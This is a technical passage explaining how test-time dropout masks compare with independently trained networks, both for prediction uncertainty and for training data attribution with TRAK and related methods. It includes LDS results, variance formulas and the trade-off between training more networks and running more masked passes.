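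Raising the dropout rate is the obvious way to make masked copies differ more. *Dropout Prediction Uncertainty Estimation Using Neuron Activation Strength* (2021) reports that the spread of predictions increases with the rate. But Zhang and colleagues warn that a higher rate often makes the individual copies much worse, which can cancel the benefit.

Diversity is not always useful, either. In *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?*, Razafindralambo, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step. They scored the images by FID, which measures how much generated images differ statistically from real ones, so lower is better. One model scored 4.83 with dropout off and 5.75 with it on. Averaging 20 masked outputs at each step gave 5.85, so it did not undo the harm from the masks. Averaging five independent models gave 4.98, compared with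 4.79 for a typical single model. Changing the starting weights to make the models more diverse did not help.

### How much can one basin hold?

If independent networks do better because they reach different basins, an ensemble confined to one basin should do worse. To test this, Lion and colleagues trained a network for 40 of 190 epochs, or passes through the data, then continued training five copies of it with different data orders. Mixing the copies' weights did not reduce accuracy, which indicates that they stayed in one basin.

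On CIFAR-100, a single network scored 73.4%, this ensemble 75.9%, and the independent ensemble 78.2%, so this ensemble achieved about half of the independent ensemble's improvement. On the easier CIFAR-10, it nearly matched the independent ensemble, with 94.2% against 94.4%. Branching earlier made the members more diverse but less likely to share a basin.

Lion and colleagues then trained each of the five continuations partly to imitate a different independently trained network. The new ensemble still occupied one basin but reached 77.6% on CIFAR-100. They conclude that the members of a strong ensemble can all lie in one basin, although finding such members without help from other basins remains difficult.

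Imitation improved the ensemble by making its members more accurate, which suggests a more limited conclusion about diversity. The members' average accuracy rose from 73.5% to 75.3% with imitation, while the gain from averaging them fell slightly, from 2.4 points to 2.2. Vision transformers, a different network design, also stayed further behind their independent ensembles on CIFAR-100 and on a harder dataset.

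These findings are compatible with those of Fort and colleagues, who sampled around finished networks. Lion and colleagues trained each member for a further 150 epochs, which gave it time to develop its own solution. Test-time dropout is closer to Fort and colleagues' sampling, because it masks finished weights without further training. Gillis and Trappenberg do not count test-time dropout among the methods that reach several modes. A single basin may contain a better ensemble than random masks can produce.

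### What masks leave fixed

Every masked copy inherits the same training history, and three parts of it stay fixed:

- Every copy comes from the same starting weights. When Fort and colleagues varied the starting weights and the data order separately, the starting weights had the larger effect on the diversity of predictions.
- Every copy comes from the same data order. Changing the order added further diversity in their experiments, especially when training took larger steps.
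- Every copy comes from the same training subset, so masks cannot show what the network would have learned from other examples. The user of an independent ensemble can choose to give each member a different subset.

The random seed can strongly affect how a network handles unfamiliar inputs, even when it hardly affects ordinary accuracy. In *Revisiting Deep Ensemble for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2023) trained five networks on ImageNet with different seeds, and all had accuracies between 74.2% and 74.5%. They then tested how well each network detected images from outside its training data, using a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar images. With one detection method, the networks wrongly accepted between 46.6% and 84.7% of unfamiliar images, depending on the seed. This was an extreme case. With a simpler method based on the highest softmax probability, they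 wrongly accepted between 55.7% and 61.0% of the same images.

Averaging over four of the networks reduced the first method's error rate from a mean of 63.1% to 40.9%. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues made small random changes to the weights of one network and averaged the results. This improved detection, but less than averaging independent networks did. They did not test dropout masks, but masked copies also come from one trained network, whose seed may be good or bad for the task.

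## How are dropout masks used to trace a prediction to its training data?

Researchers usually average gradient-based attributions over many independently trained networks. Deng and colleagues train only a few networks and replace the rest with dropout-masked copies of those few, a method they call the dropout ensemble. They tested it most widely with TRAK.

### Measuring the quality of attributions

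Attribution scores are hard to verify. People can look at the training photographs with the highest scores, but photographs that look alike don't necessarily influence each other's predictions. Retraining without each example in turn is more reliable but takes too much computation for large datasets. People can also test the scores on a practical task, such as finding wrong labels, but the result then depends on the task.

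*TRAK* introduced a different test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), which measures how well attribution scores predict the outputs of networks trained on only part of the data.

Let *τ*(*z*)_i be the score of training example *i* for test example *z*. Most attribution methods treat the influence of a group as the sum of its members' influences, so the prediction for a training subset *S*′ is

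*g*(*z*, *S*′) = Σ *τ*(*z*)_i, summed over the examples in *S*′.

To compute the LDS, researchers draw *m* random subsets *S*₁ to *S*_m, each with the same fraction of the training data. They train a network on each subset and record its output for *z*, written *f*(*z*; *S*_j). Then

LDS(*τ*, *z*) = *ρ*({*f*(*z*; *S*_j)}, {*g*(*z*, *S*_j)}), with *j* running from 1 to *m*.

Here *ρ* is the Spearman rank correlation, which is 1 if the two lists put the subsets in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and around 0 if they are unrelated. A method's overall LDS is the average of its LDS scores over many test examples.

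Suppose a method gives four training photographs scores of 3, 1, −1 and 0 for the output "cat", and researchers retrain the model on four pairs of them.

| Training subset | Sum of scores | Output after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs 1 and 2 | 4 | 2.1 |
| Photographs 1 and 3 | 2 | 1.7 |
| Photographs 2 and 4 | 1 | 0.2 |
| Photographs 3 and 4 | −1 | 0.5 |

The sums put the last two subsets in the wrong order, so the LDS for this test example is 0.8. The LDS depends only on the order, so multiplying every score by the same positive number would not change it.

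The retrained outputs also depend on the random seed. The main experiments in *TRAK* use 100 subsets, each with half of the data, and average the outputs of five networks per subset. Deng and colleagues use 50 subsets, also with half of the data, and train one network on each. Seed noise lowers the maximum LDS that attribution scores can reach, so LDS values from the two papers are not directly comparable.

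A direct way to get good scores under this definition is to train networks on many random subsets and fit the scores that best predict the networks' outputs. These scores, known as datamodels, do well on the LDS but can require tens or hundreds of thousands of trained networks. TRAK is designed to reach similar quality with far fewer.

### How TRAK works

TRAK approximates a neural network by logistic regression, a simple model for which a standard formula estimates the effect of removing a training example. The link between them is the choice of output. If *p* is the probability that the network gives to the correct class, TRAK uses

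*f* = log(*p* / (1 − *p*)).

If a model gives the correct class probability *p*, the log-odds *f* = log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) are 0 when *p* = 0.5 and about 1.4 when *p* = 0.8. For any number of classes, the usual classifier loss, −log *p*, equals log(1 + e^(−*f*)), the loss of a logistic regression.

In logistic regression, *f* is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant. Let *x*_i hold the inputs of training example *i*, *p*_i the probability that the model gives to its correct label, *X* a matrix with one row per training example, and *R* a diagonal matrix with entries *p*_i(1 − *p*_i). The one-step Newton formula estimates how much the output for a test input *x* would fall if example *i* left the training set:

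*τ*_i = (1 − *p*_i) · *x*ᵀ(*X*ᵀ*RX*)⁻¹*x*_i / [1 − *p*_i(1 − *p*_i) · *x*_iᵀ(*X*ᵀ*RX*)⁻¹*x*_i].

It uses the slope and curvature of the loss to take one step from the trained weights towards the weights that training without example *i* would produce. TRAK adapts this formula to neural networks in five steps.

1. Linearise the network. For weights *θ* close to the trained weights *θ*\*, the output is roughly *f*(*z*; *θ*\*) + ∇*f*(*z*; *θ*\*)ᵀ(*θ* − *θ*\*), where ∇*f* is the gradient of the output with respect to the weights. This is a logistic regression in which the gradient takes the place of the inputs *x*.
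2. Shorten the gradients, which have one entry per weight, by multiplying them by a matrix of random numbers *P*. This random projection gives *φ*(*z*) = *P*ᵀ∇*f*(*z*; *θ*\*) and roughly preserves the inner products between gradients, apart from an overall scale. Deng and colleagues shorten every gradient to 2,048 numbers, even for an image classifier with 4.83 million weights.
3. Put the shortened gradients into the Newton formula. TRAK's developers found that *R* and the denominator had little effect, so they left both out. The scores for all training examples are then *φ*(*z*)ᵀ(*Φ*ᵀ*Φ*)⁻¹*Φ*ᵀ*Q*.
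4. Repeat the calculation on several networks, each trained on a random subset of the data, and average.
5. Move every score towards zero by a fixed amount and set the smallest scores to exactly zero, on the assumption that each output depends on only a few training examples.

In step 3, *φ*(*z*) is the shortened gradient for the test example, and *Φ* is a matrix whose rows are the shortened gradients for the training examples. Together they measure how similar the test example is to each training example, giving less weight to similarities that much of the training set shares. *Q* is a diagonal matrix that holds 1 − *p*_i for each training example, so examples that the network predicts confidently get little weight. If two training photographs are equally similar to the test photograph but have *p*_i = 0.6 and *p*_i = 0.99, the first gets a score 40 times as large.

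For step 4, write *a*(*z*) = *φ*(*z*)ᵀ(*Φ*ᵀ*Φ*)⁻¹*Φ*ᵀ, which holds one similarity per training example. With *I* networks, numbered *s* = 1 to *I*, the score before step 5 is

*τ*(*z*) = [(1/*I*) Σ *a*_s(*z*)] · [(1/*I*) Σ *Q*_s].

TRAK averages the two parts separately mainly for numerical stability. It trains on random subsets to handle redundant data better. If a training set contains two copies of a photograph, for example, removing one barely changes the network, even if removing both would.

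*Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* (Tong, Zou and colleagues, 2026) shows that TRAK's linearisation and projection steps can both cause large errors, whereas its Newton step adds little. TRAK can therefore rank individual training examples quite differently from true leave-one-out influence, although it still separates strong influences from weak ones. The paper's main proofs cover models with fewer weights than training examples, so they don't cover the smallest network in Deng and colleagues' experiments, which has about 110,000 weights and 5,000 training examples.

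### Why seed differences are noise here

When two networks are trained on the same photographs and their predictions differ only because of their random seeds, the difference can't be traced to any photograph, so it is noise for attribution.

*Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats the outputs from repeated training as a distribution and examines how the training data affect it. A training example could make outputs vary more between seeds without changing their average, and an attribution method that estimates only the effect on the average would miss this. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) has the same limitation when each target is an average over several networks.

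### The dropout ensemble

Deng and colleagues' method keeps the TRAK calculation and adds masks to it:

1. Train *I* networks from different seeds, each with dropout and on a random half of the training data.
2. Turn dropout back on in each trained network and draw *D* masks, which gives *I* × *D* masked networks.
3. Under each mask, compute the gradients for the training and test examples and the probabilities for the training examples. Use these to calculate *a*(*z*) and *Q*.
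4. Average *a*(*z*) over all the masked networks, do the same for *Q*, and multiply the two averages.

With *d* numbering the masks, the result is

*τ*(*z*) = [(1/*ID*) Σ_s Σ_d *a*_s,d(*z*)] · [(1/*ID*) Σ_s Σ_d *Q*_s,d].

The experiments use dropout on the same layers as in training, at a rate of 10% throughout. When a mask switches off a unit, the weights connected to it have zero gradient in that pass, so the comparison between examples under each mask uses only part of the network.

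Each pass also draws a new random projection, so repeated passes would reduce projection noise even with dropout off. An improvement with *D* therefore does not by itself show that the masks helped. Deng and colleagues ran a separate comparison to distinguish the two effects.

### The forward-only variant

Most of the work in each masked pass goes into the gradients. *Q* needs only a forward run, because it contains nothing but probabilities. Deng and colleagues therefore tried using masks for *Q* alone and computing *a*(*z*) once per network with dropout off:

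*τ*(*z*) = [(1/*I*) Σ_s *a*_s(*z*)] · [(1/*ID*) Σ_s Σ_d *Q*_s,d].

Somewhat to their surprise, this worked about as well as the full version, and it took less time.

In this formula, the masks change only one number for each training example, its average value of 1 − *p*_i, which is the same for every test example. If the masks double that number for one training photograph, its score doubles for every test photograph. The masks cannot turn a helpful example into a harmful one, because 1 − *p*_i is never negative, and they cannot change which test photographs it resembles. The similar performance of the two versions suggests that much of the benefit of masks in TRAK comes from adjusting how much each training example counts overall.

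### Influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos

The same scheme works with simpler gradient-based methods. Write *g*(*z*) for the gradient of the output for example *z* with respect to the weights. For one network, Deng and colleagues define three alternatives to TRAK:

- Influence functions use *g*(*z*_i)ᵀ*H*⁻¹*g*(*z*), where *H* is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature of the training loss.
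- Grad-Dot uses the plain inner product *g*(*z*)ᵀ*g*(*z*_i).
- Grad-Cos divides that product by the lengths of the two gradients, so only their directions matter.

The dropout ensemble computes the chosen score under every mask on every network and averages the *I* × *D* results. These methods use no random projection, so passes on the same network differ only in their dropout masks. They also lack a separate probability term like *Q*, so the forward-only variant does not apply to them.

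Influence functions use the inverse of *H*, which is impractical to compute directly for a large network. Deng and colleagues instead use conjugate gradients, which multiplies *H* by a series of vectors to approach the answer step by step. This procedure assumes that *H* stays the same throughout, but *H* changes if the software draws a new mask between steps, and the steps then no longer solve one well-defined problem.

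### One mask for all examples, or a new one each time?

Deng and colleagues' formulas treat each masked network as a fixed model, which implies that all training and test examples in a pass share one mask. Ordinary dropout layers instead draw new random zeros on every forward call, according to the documentation of alr, a library that reuses PyTorch's dropout classes unchanged.

TRAIS-Lab, the research group behind the dropout ensemble, maintains *dattri*, a software library for data attribution. Its function for dropout ensembles turns on all dropout layers, or selected ones, at a rate the user sets. The usage examples include no argument for a mask or random seed. TRAIS-Lab's documentation shows gradients computed through the model's forward pass, including its dropout layers. According to TRAIS-Lab's *Attributors*, the TRAK class processes the training data in one call and the test data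 in another, with no documented option to reuse a mask from the first call in the second.

The documentation therefore suggests, but does not confirm, that dattri redraws the masks, at least between the training and test examples. Users can check by computing the gradient for one example twice with dropout on. If the results differ, the mask has changed. Sharing a mask takes little extra code. For example, a function in LM-Polygraph's *Source code for lm_polygraph.utils.ensemble_utils.dropout* draws one mask and repeats it for every example in a batch.

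The choice does not affect the expected result of the forward-only variant, because *Q* averages each training example's own probability and never compares two examples under the same mask. It does matter in the full version, where *a*(*z*) compares the gradients of two examples and therefore depends on whether they had the same units switched off.

### What averaging over masks can change

A small Grad-Dot calculation shows when masks can affect a ranking. It uses only the output weights, which connect the last hidden units to the output. The gradient for each weight is the value of the hidden unit that feeds it. In this calculation, two hidden units have values (2, 1) for the test example, (1, 3) for training example A and (2, 0) for training example B. With dropout off, A scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 3 = 5 and B scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4.

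Now let each unit stay on with probability *q* = 0.5, so dropout doubles the values of the units that stay on. All three examples share the same mask.

| Units left on | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 20 | 16 |
| First only | 8 | 16 |
| Second only | 12 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 10 | 8 |

B comes out ahead under one of the four masks, but the averages are exactly twice the original scores, so the ranking is unchanged. In general, shared masks multiply every such score by 1/*q* on average. As in the one-weight model, averaging only removes noise the masks introduced, and the LDS would stay the same.

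With separate masks for the test and training examples, the averages are 5 and 4, so the ranking again stays the same. But separate masks give noisier estimates. Estimating either score with the same relative precision takes 1 + 1/*q* times as many passes, which is three times as many here and about twice as many at Deng and colleagues' dropout rate of 10%.

The result also holds for the lower weights of a network with one hidden layer, provided that dropout applies only to the hidden units and Grad-Dot uses the raw output. Any improvement in the ranking must therefore come from parts of the calculation that are nonlinear in the mask, namely deeper layers, the matrix inverse and the probabilities.

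Deeper layers can change a ranking because units in one layer respond to whichever units remain on in the layer below. Take a second-layer ReLU unit that outputs the first unit's value minus the second's, or zero if the difference is negative. Let the first-layer values be (2, 1) for the test example, (4, 2) for training example C and (3, 0) for training example D. The unit then outputs 1, 2 and 3. Applying dropout to the first layer, again with *q* = 0.5, gives these Grad-Dot scores for the weight that follows the ReLU unit:

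| Masks | Score of C | Score of D |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout off | 2 | 3 |
| Same mask for test and training examples, averaged | 10 | 9 |
| Separate masks, averaged | 4.5 | 4.5 |

C ranks first with shared masks but ties with separate masks, so the choice of masks can affect the result. Ranking C first seems sensible because its first-layer values have the same pattern as the test example's at twice the size, but only retraining could show which ranking is better.

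The matrix inverse in TRAK and the Hessian inverse in influence functions are also nonlinear, so averaging scores over masks gives a different result from averaging the matrices first and inverting once. For example, if *Φ*ᵀ*Φ* were a single number, equal to 1 under one mask and 4 under another, the inverse of the average would be 0.4, while the average of the inverses would be 0.625. Grad-Cos is nonlinear even for output weights, because it divides by the lengths of the masked gradients. With dropout off, B scores higher than A, at 0.89 against 0.71, but averaging over the four shared masks reverses the order, with A at 0.68 and B at 0.47. Pairs that include an all-zero gradient count as zero in that average.

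The probabilities are the only nonlinear part that the forward-only variant masks. Suppose the output *f* is 6 for one training example and 2 for another, so their weights in *Q* are 0.0025 and 0.12. If masks move each output up or down by 4 with equal chance, the average weights become 0.06 and 0.44. The weight of the first example, which the network predicts more confidently, grows 24-fold and the other weight less than fourfold, so the ratio between them falls from about 48 to about 7. Masks can therefore restore some influence to training examples that TRAK gives almost no weight because the network with dropout off has learned them so well.

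## How close do masks come to independent models in data attribution?

In experiments by Deng and colleagues, a few networks run under many dropout masks gave better attributions than five to ten times as many independent networks run once each. Much of this advantage came from repeating TRAK's random projection and would have appeared without any masks. In the only setting where the published figures allow a comparison with equal numbers of projections, one masked network did about as well as two and a half independent ones.

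### The four settings

Deng and colleagues tested four combinations of data and network, each with 5,000 training examples. These included small fully connected networks trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on CIFAR-2, the cat and dog images from CIFAR-10. They also trained ResNet-9, a small convolutional network, on CIFAR-2.

The remaining network, a Music Transformer, was trained on MAESTRO, a collection of piano performances. It treats music as a sequence of events, such as the start or end of a note, and predicts the next one. Deng and colleagues gave it 178 prompts, had it generate one event after each, and attributed that event to the training sequences.

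The fully connected networks had two hidden layers with dropout after each, and ResNet-9 had dropout after every convolutional layer.

### Results with TRAK

For any fixed number of trained networks, adding masked passes raised the LDS substantially. The table gives the comparisons that Deng and colleagues highlight.

| Setting | Weights per network | Masks tried per network | Networks with masks | Independent networks outperformed |
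|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 0.11 million | 10, 25 or 50 | 5 | 25 |
| CIFAR-2, fully connected | 0.38 million | 10, 25 or 50 | 5 | 25 |
| CIFAR-2, ResNet-9 | 4.83 million | 10, 25 or 50 | 5 | 25 |
| MAESTRO, Music Transformer | 13.11 million | 3, 10 or 25 | 1 | 10 |

Training five networks instead of 25 saves 80% of the training time, and training one instead of ten saves 90%. The music result is the most striking because one training run did better than ten. It also comes from the largest of the four networks, which is the only generative one.

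Deng and colleagues do not specify how many masks each of these comparisons used, which matters because every masked pass draws its own random projection. Five classifiers make 50 passes with ten masks each and 250 with 50 masks each, while 25 independent networks make 25. The masked ensembles therefore averaged over two to ten times as many projections, despite having fewer trained networks.

### Methods without a random projection

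For influence functions, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos, any benefit from extra passes must come from the masks. Deng and colleagues tested these methods only on MNIST because none worked well in the harder settings. One network with ten masks matched ten independent networks for influence functions and Grad-Dot, and five for Grad-Cos.

These results are good evidence that masks help, but an independent ensemble was not hard to match here. The plotted LDS values are about 0.07 to 0.09 for Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos and about 0.07 to 0.18 for influence functions, while TRAK scored 0.275 on the same data with five independent networks. Using ten networks instead of one barely improved Grad-Dot, presumably because most of its error is the same from seed to seed. A small gain from masks was therefore enough to match the ten networks.

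### How much of TRAK's gain comes from the masks?

For TRAK, Deng and colleagues ran a comparison that separates masks from projections. They repeated the calculation 10 or 25 times per network with dropout off, so that only the random projection changed, and compared the result with the same number of masked passes. They did this for the MNIST network and report these LDS values:

| Passes on each network | 1 network | 3 networks | 5 networks |
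|---|---|---|---|
| 1, dropout off (plain TRAK) | 0.122 | 0.217 | 0.275 |
| 10, dropout off | 0.210 | 0.335 | 0.398 |
| 10, with masks | 0.249 | 0.399 | 0.457 |
| 25, dropout off | 0.217 | 0.351 | 0.413 |
| 25, with masks | 0.316 | 0.458 | 0.502 |

With one network, 25 masked passes raise the LDS from 0.122 to 0.316, a gain of 0.194. Repeating the projection 25 times with dropout off raises it to 0.217, a gain of 0.095. So about half of the improvement does not depend on dropout. With ten passes, that share is about 70% (0.088 of 0.127). With three and five networks, it is between 56% and 61% at 25 passes and between 65% and 68% at ten. These shares and the other ratios below are calculated from the published table.

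Projections matter this much because compressing a gradient to 2,048 numbers adds a lot of noise. Suppose two gradients each have length 1 and their inner product is 0.02. After a typical random projection, the inner product is still 0.02 on average, but its standard deviation is about 1/√2048, or 0.022, which is larger than the true value. Averaging over 25 projections reduces the standard deviation to about 0.004. TRAK also multiplies by an inverse matrix, which changes the size of the error, but averaging still reduces it.

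Getting this part of the gain should also take less computation than running masked passes. With dropout off, a network's gradients are the same every time, so a program can compute them once and project them 25 times, rather than computing new gradients for every masked pass.

Going from 10 to 25 passes on one network adds only 0.007 with dropout off but 0.067 with masks. Projection noise is mostly gone by the tenth pass, and the masks account for about nine tenths of the 0.067 gain.

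The table doesn't include many masks with a single fixed projection. Masks and projections might partly remove the same noise, in which case masks alone would help more than the difference between the rows suggests. The table shows how much masks add once the projection noise is low, which is more useful to anyone who can repeat the projection with little compute.

### How many independent networks is a masked one worth?

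One network with 25 masks scores about as well as 2.5 independent networks when each independent network also gets 25 projections. The masked network scores 0.316, and the estimate comes from interpolating linearly between one independent network, which scores 0.217, and three, which score 0.351. The masked network also beats five independent networks under plain TRAK, which score 0.275, but plain TRAK uses only one projection per network.

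A straight line ignores diminishing returns. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* uses a formula that allows for them, on the assumption that the noise in the attributions is independent between networks. In the notation used here, it is

LDS(*I*) ≈ *L* / √(1 + *c*/*I*),

where *L* is the score that an unlimited number of networks would reach and *c* is the variance of the noise in one network's attributions divided by the variance of the signal. The formula is derived for ordinary correlation and holds approximately for rank correlation. If *L* and *c* are chosen to match the dropout-off results for one and five networks, the prediction for three is within 0.007 of the actual value. The same curve then gives the number of independent networks that would equal each masked ensemble with the same number of passes per network.

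| Networks with masks | Independent equivalent, 10 passes each | Independent equivalent, 25 passes each |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.4 |
| 3 | 5 | 7 |
| 5 | 8 | 10 |

The values above five are extrapolations, because the published comparison stops at five networks, but the pattern is fairly steady. On this task, ten masked passes make each trained network worth about 1.5 networks without masks, and 25 passes make it worth a little over two. That is a real saving, but well short of the fivefold one in the headline comparison for MNIST.

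The formula also gives a rough estimate of how much noise the masks remove. With 25 unmasked passes, *c* is about 9.5, so the noise in a single network's attributions far exceeds the signal. With 25 masks, *c* is about 3.1, which suggests that masks remove around two thirds of the noise left after averaging over projections. Only further training runs can reduce the rest. The estimate rests on very few points, and the table gives no error ranges, so the true fraction could be quite different. Seed noise in the retrained outputs has little effect on these ratios because it lowers all the LDS values by roughly the same factor.

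Masked passes also score higher than the same number of unmasked passes in every column of the LDS table, so averaging over masks does more here than remove the noise the masks introduced.

Some of the remaining noise probably comes from the choice of training data. A single network trained on half of the examples is not trained on the other 2,500, regardless of the number of masks. With five independently drawn halves, only about 3% of the examples are missing from all of them. According to *TRAK*, one reason to vary the halves is that the LDS is measured over many different subsets, while the scores from one network are specific to the subset it was trained on. The paper also reports marginally better results when each network scores every training example, including those it wasn't trained on. This makes attribution from one network possible, but half of the examples it scores had no part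 in its training.

### A puzzle in the forward-only results

Deng and colleagues tested the forward-only variant, which masks only the probabilities in *Q*, with five networks in all four settings. Its LDS was comparable to that of the full version, which is hard to reconcile with the MNIST table. According to its formula, the forward-only variant computes the gradient part once per network, so it would have only one projection per network. With five networks and ten passes, the full version improves on plain TRAK by 0.182, and masks account for only 0.059 of that. To match the full version without the additional projections, masking *Q* alone would have to add about three times as much as masks add in the full version.

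That is possible, since masking the gradients could offset part of the benefit from *Q*. It is also possible that the software keeps each network's gradients and projects them again for every mask, a step that would not appear in the formula. Deng and colleagues did not repeat the dropout-off comparison for this variant. Without it, the success of the forward-only version is weaker evidence than it first seems that masks help by reweighting the training examples.

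### How far the results extend

All of this evidence comes from small problems. The largest network has 13 million weights, and the 5,000 MNIST examples are less than a tenth of the dataset. Only the experiment on the smallest network separates the effect of masks from that of projections, so the published results don't show how much of the ResNet-9 or music gain came from dropout. If projections mattered as much for music as for MNIST, the single masked Music Transformer would still be useful, but it would not match ten independent networks with the same number of projections.

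Deng and colleagues used only a 10% dropout rate, which switches off about 13 of the 128 units in the first hidden layer of the MNIST network, so their experiments do not show whether another rate would work better. The experiments also do not cover networks trained without dropout, where masks would introduce a disturbance absent from training.

No other group appears to have published a replication by December 2026. TRAIS-Lab's dattri library supports dropout ensembles, but the paper introducing it benchmarks TRAK only with 1, 10 or 50 independent networks. Later studies of attribution also train their ensemble members separately. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) runs TRAK on models that each learn from half of the data. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* cites Deng and colleagues for the value of ensembles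 but averages over independently trained networks. *Toward Efficient Influence Function* uses dropout to shorten the gradients in influence functions, not to create an ensemble.

*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to the idea behind masks. It fine-tunes many slightly perturbed copies of one model and scores a training example by how closely its loss rises and falls with the test example's loss across the copies. On CIFAR-10 with ResNet-9, this gave a higher LDS than TRAK. Masks would supply perturbed copies without fine-tuning, but the paper mentions dropout only as a way to estimate uncertainty and does not test it for attribution.

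Better influence calculations may reduce the need for masks. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) improved influence functions by computing the effect of the inverse Hessian more accurately. Their method, ASTRA, reached an LDS of around 0.5 with a single network in many settings, and averaging over separately trained networks often raised this to 0.6. These values are not directly comparable with those of Deng and colleagues, because Wang and colleagues averaged several retrained networks for each target.

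ASTRA uses no random projection, so repeated passes have no projection noise to remove. It also tended to gain more from independent ensembles than the less accurate calculation did. Wang and colleagues suggest that the main source of error is the calculation in some settings and an assumption behind the method in others, such as the existence of a single best set of weights. Averaging over several networks can partly correct the second kind of error. Masks might also help with it, but Wang and colleagues did not try them.

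## How many masked passes are needed?

About ten masked passes are often enough for a stable average prediction, or for ranking predictions by uncertainty. Estimating the spread of an individual prediction to within about 10% takes around 50 passes. With TRAK, where each pass is much noisier, attributions still improve noticeably between 10 and 25 passes. In every case, additional passes help less and less as results approach a limit set by the trained networks.

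### How the noise in an average falls

Suppose network *i* gives the score *s*_id under its mask number *d*. The score has three parts:

*s*_id = *μ* + *m*_i + *e*_id.

Here *μ* is the average over all possible training seeds and masks. The model part, *m*_i, is the difference between *μ* and network *i*'s average over all masks, and it has variance *a*. The mask part, *e*_id, is what a particular mask adds to that network's average, and it has variance *b*.

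Averaging over *I* networks with *D* masks each gives

*μ* + (1/*I*) Σ *m*_i + (1/*ID*) Σ Σ *e*_id.

The first sum has *I* independent terms and the double sum has *I* × *D*, so the variance of the average is

*a*/*I* + *b*/(*ID*).

This is the earlier formula for seed and mask noise in shorter notation. The table shows the variance for *a* = 1 and *b* = 4.

| Masks per network | One network | Five networks |
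|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.28 |
| 50 | 1.08 | 0.22 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.20 |

Increasing the number of masks from one to ten reduces a single network's variance from 5 to 1.4, but another 40 masks reduce it by only 0.32. More masks cannot reduce it below 1, which five networks reach with one masked pass each. To come within 10% of this limit, a user needs 10 × *b*/*a* masks per network, or 40 in this example.

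A user with at least two trained networks can estimate both variances. The variance between passes on the same network estimates *b*. The variance between the networks' averages estimates *a* + *b*/*D*, so subtracting *b*/*D* leaves *a*. With only two or three networks, this estimate of *a* is very rough for any single score, so it helps to pool the estimates over many scores. With one network, the user cannot estimate *a*, even with many masks.

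### Dividing the time between training and masks

Let *t*_train be the time needed to train one network, and *t*_score the time for one masked pass over all the examples of interest. The total time is then *I* × (*t*_train + *D* × *t*_score). Reaching a target variance *V* takes *I* = (*a* + *b*/*D*)/*V* networks. Substituting this into the total time gives

(*a t*_train + *b t*_score + *a D t*_score + *b t*_train/*D*) / *V*.

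Only the last two terms in the brackets depend on *D*. One grows with *D* and the other shrinks, and their sum is smallest when they are equal. The cheapest number of masks per network is therefore

*D* = √((*b*/*a*) × (*t*_train/*t*_score)).

The target *V* drops out, so a stricter target calls for more networks but not for more masks on each.

With *a* = 1, *b* = 4 and training that takes as long as 100 passes, the best choice is 20 masks per network. Five networks with 20 masks each reach a variance of 0.24 in the time of 600 passes. With one mask per network, the same variance would take 21 networks and the time of more than 2,100 passes. Ignoring rounding to whole networks, 10 or 40 masks per network take only 7% more time than 20 for the same variance. Overestimating *b*/*a* fourfold only doubles *D*, so errors in that ratio do limited harm.

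The formula assumes that training more networks is an option. Someone with one finished network has already done the training and can add passes until *b*/*D* is small compared with the precision they need.

It also compares masked passes only with each other. A network with dropout off has no mask noise, so one pass may be enough. In the example, training a network and running it with 20 masks takes the time of 120 passes and gives a score with a variance of 1.2. Training a network and running it once with dropout off takes the time of 101 passes. The masks therefore save time overall only if the unmasked score has a variance between seeds above 1.43 (1.2 × 120/101). Otherwise, turning dropout off and spending the time on training more networks is better.

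### A shift that averaging leaves in place

The variance formula describes scatter around *μ*, but masks can also weaken the network and so move *μ* away from the right answer. If *μ* is off by an amount *B*, the expected squared error is

*B*² + *a*/*I* + *b*/(*ID*),

and neither more networks nor more masks reduce *B*².

Dutta, Nizar and colleagues (2024), in *Visual Analysis of Prediction Uncertainty in Neural Networks for Deep Image Synthesis*, trained networks to draw a scientific simulation from any viewing angle. On all three datasets, the average of 100 masked passes at a 10% dropout rate scored lower on image quality than one run of a network of the same design without dropout. The averages had peak signal-to-noise ratios of 30.4, 32.3 and 32.7 decibels, compared with 31.0, 32.7 and 32.8 for the single network (higher is better).

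The differences are small, and dropout during training may explain part of them, because the second network was also trained without it. But quality also fell slowly as the dropout rate rose, even though every average used 100 passes. Averaging itself works well on this task, since averaging 20 independent networks without dropout gave scores between 34.6 and 35.0.

### Forecasting the gain from a larger ensemble

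Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse forecast a large ensemble's LDS from a few of its members, without running the full ensemble, in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*. They do this by separating noise in the retrained networks from noise in the attribution scores.

The retrained outputs that the LDS uses as targets vary with the seed. Let *λ* be the variance of this noise divided by the variance of the real differences between subsets. With *R* retrained networks per subset, the measured correlation is

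true correlation / √(1 + *λ*/*R*).

The median *λ* was 3.43 for ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10. It was much lower for two language models, at 0.19 for BERT on a task about whether a sentence answers a question and 0.39 for GPT-2 on Wikipedia text. When *λ* is 3.43, the measured correlation is 77% of the true correlation with five retrained networks per subset, and 48% with one. Using more masks does not reduce this noise in the targets.

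Retraining at least twice on each subset lets us estimate the size of this noise and correct for it. We can use the same estimate to calculate the usual five-network LDS from two networks per subset. In the tests, this approach reached the same accuracy with two to five times fewer retrained networks.

For the attribution scores, Vary and colleagues use the ratio *c* of noise to signal that appeared in the previous section. They estimate it by subtracting one ensemble member's predictions from another's. The shared signal cancels, and half of the remaining variance is the noise of one member. The forecast from *K* members to *I* members is then

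LDS(*I*) ≈ LDS(*K*) × √((1 + *c*/*K*) / (1 + *c*/*I*)).

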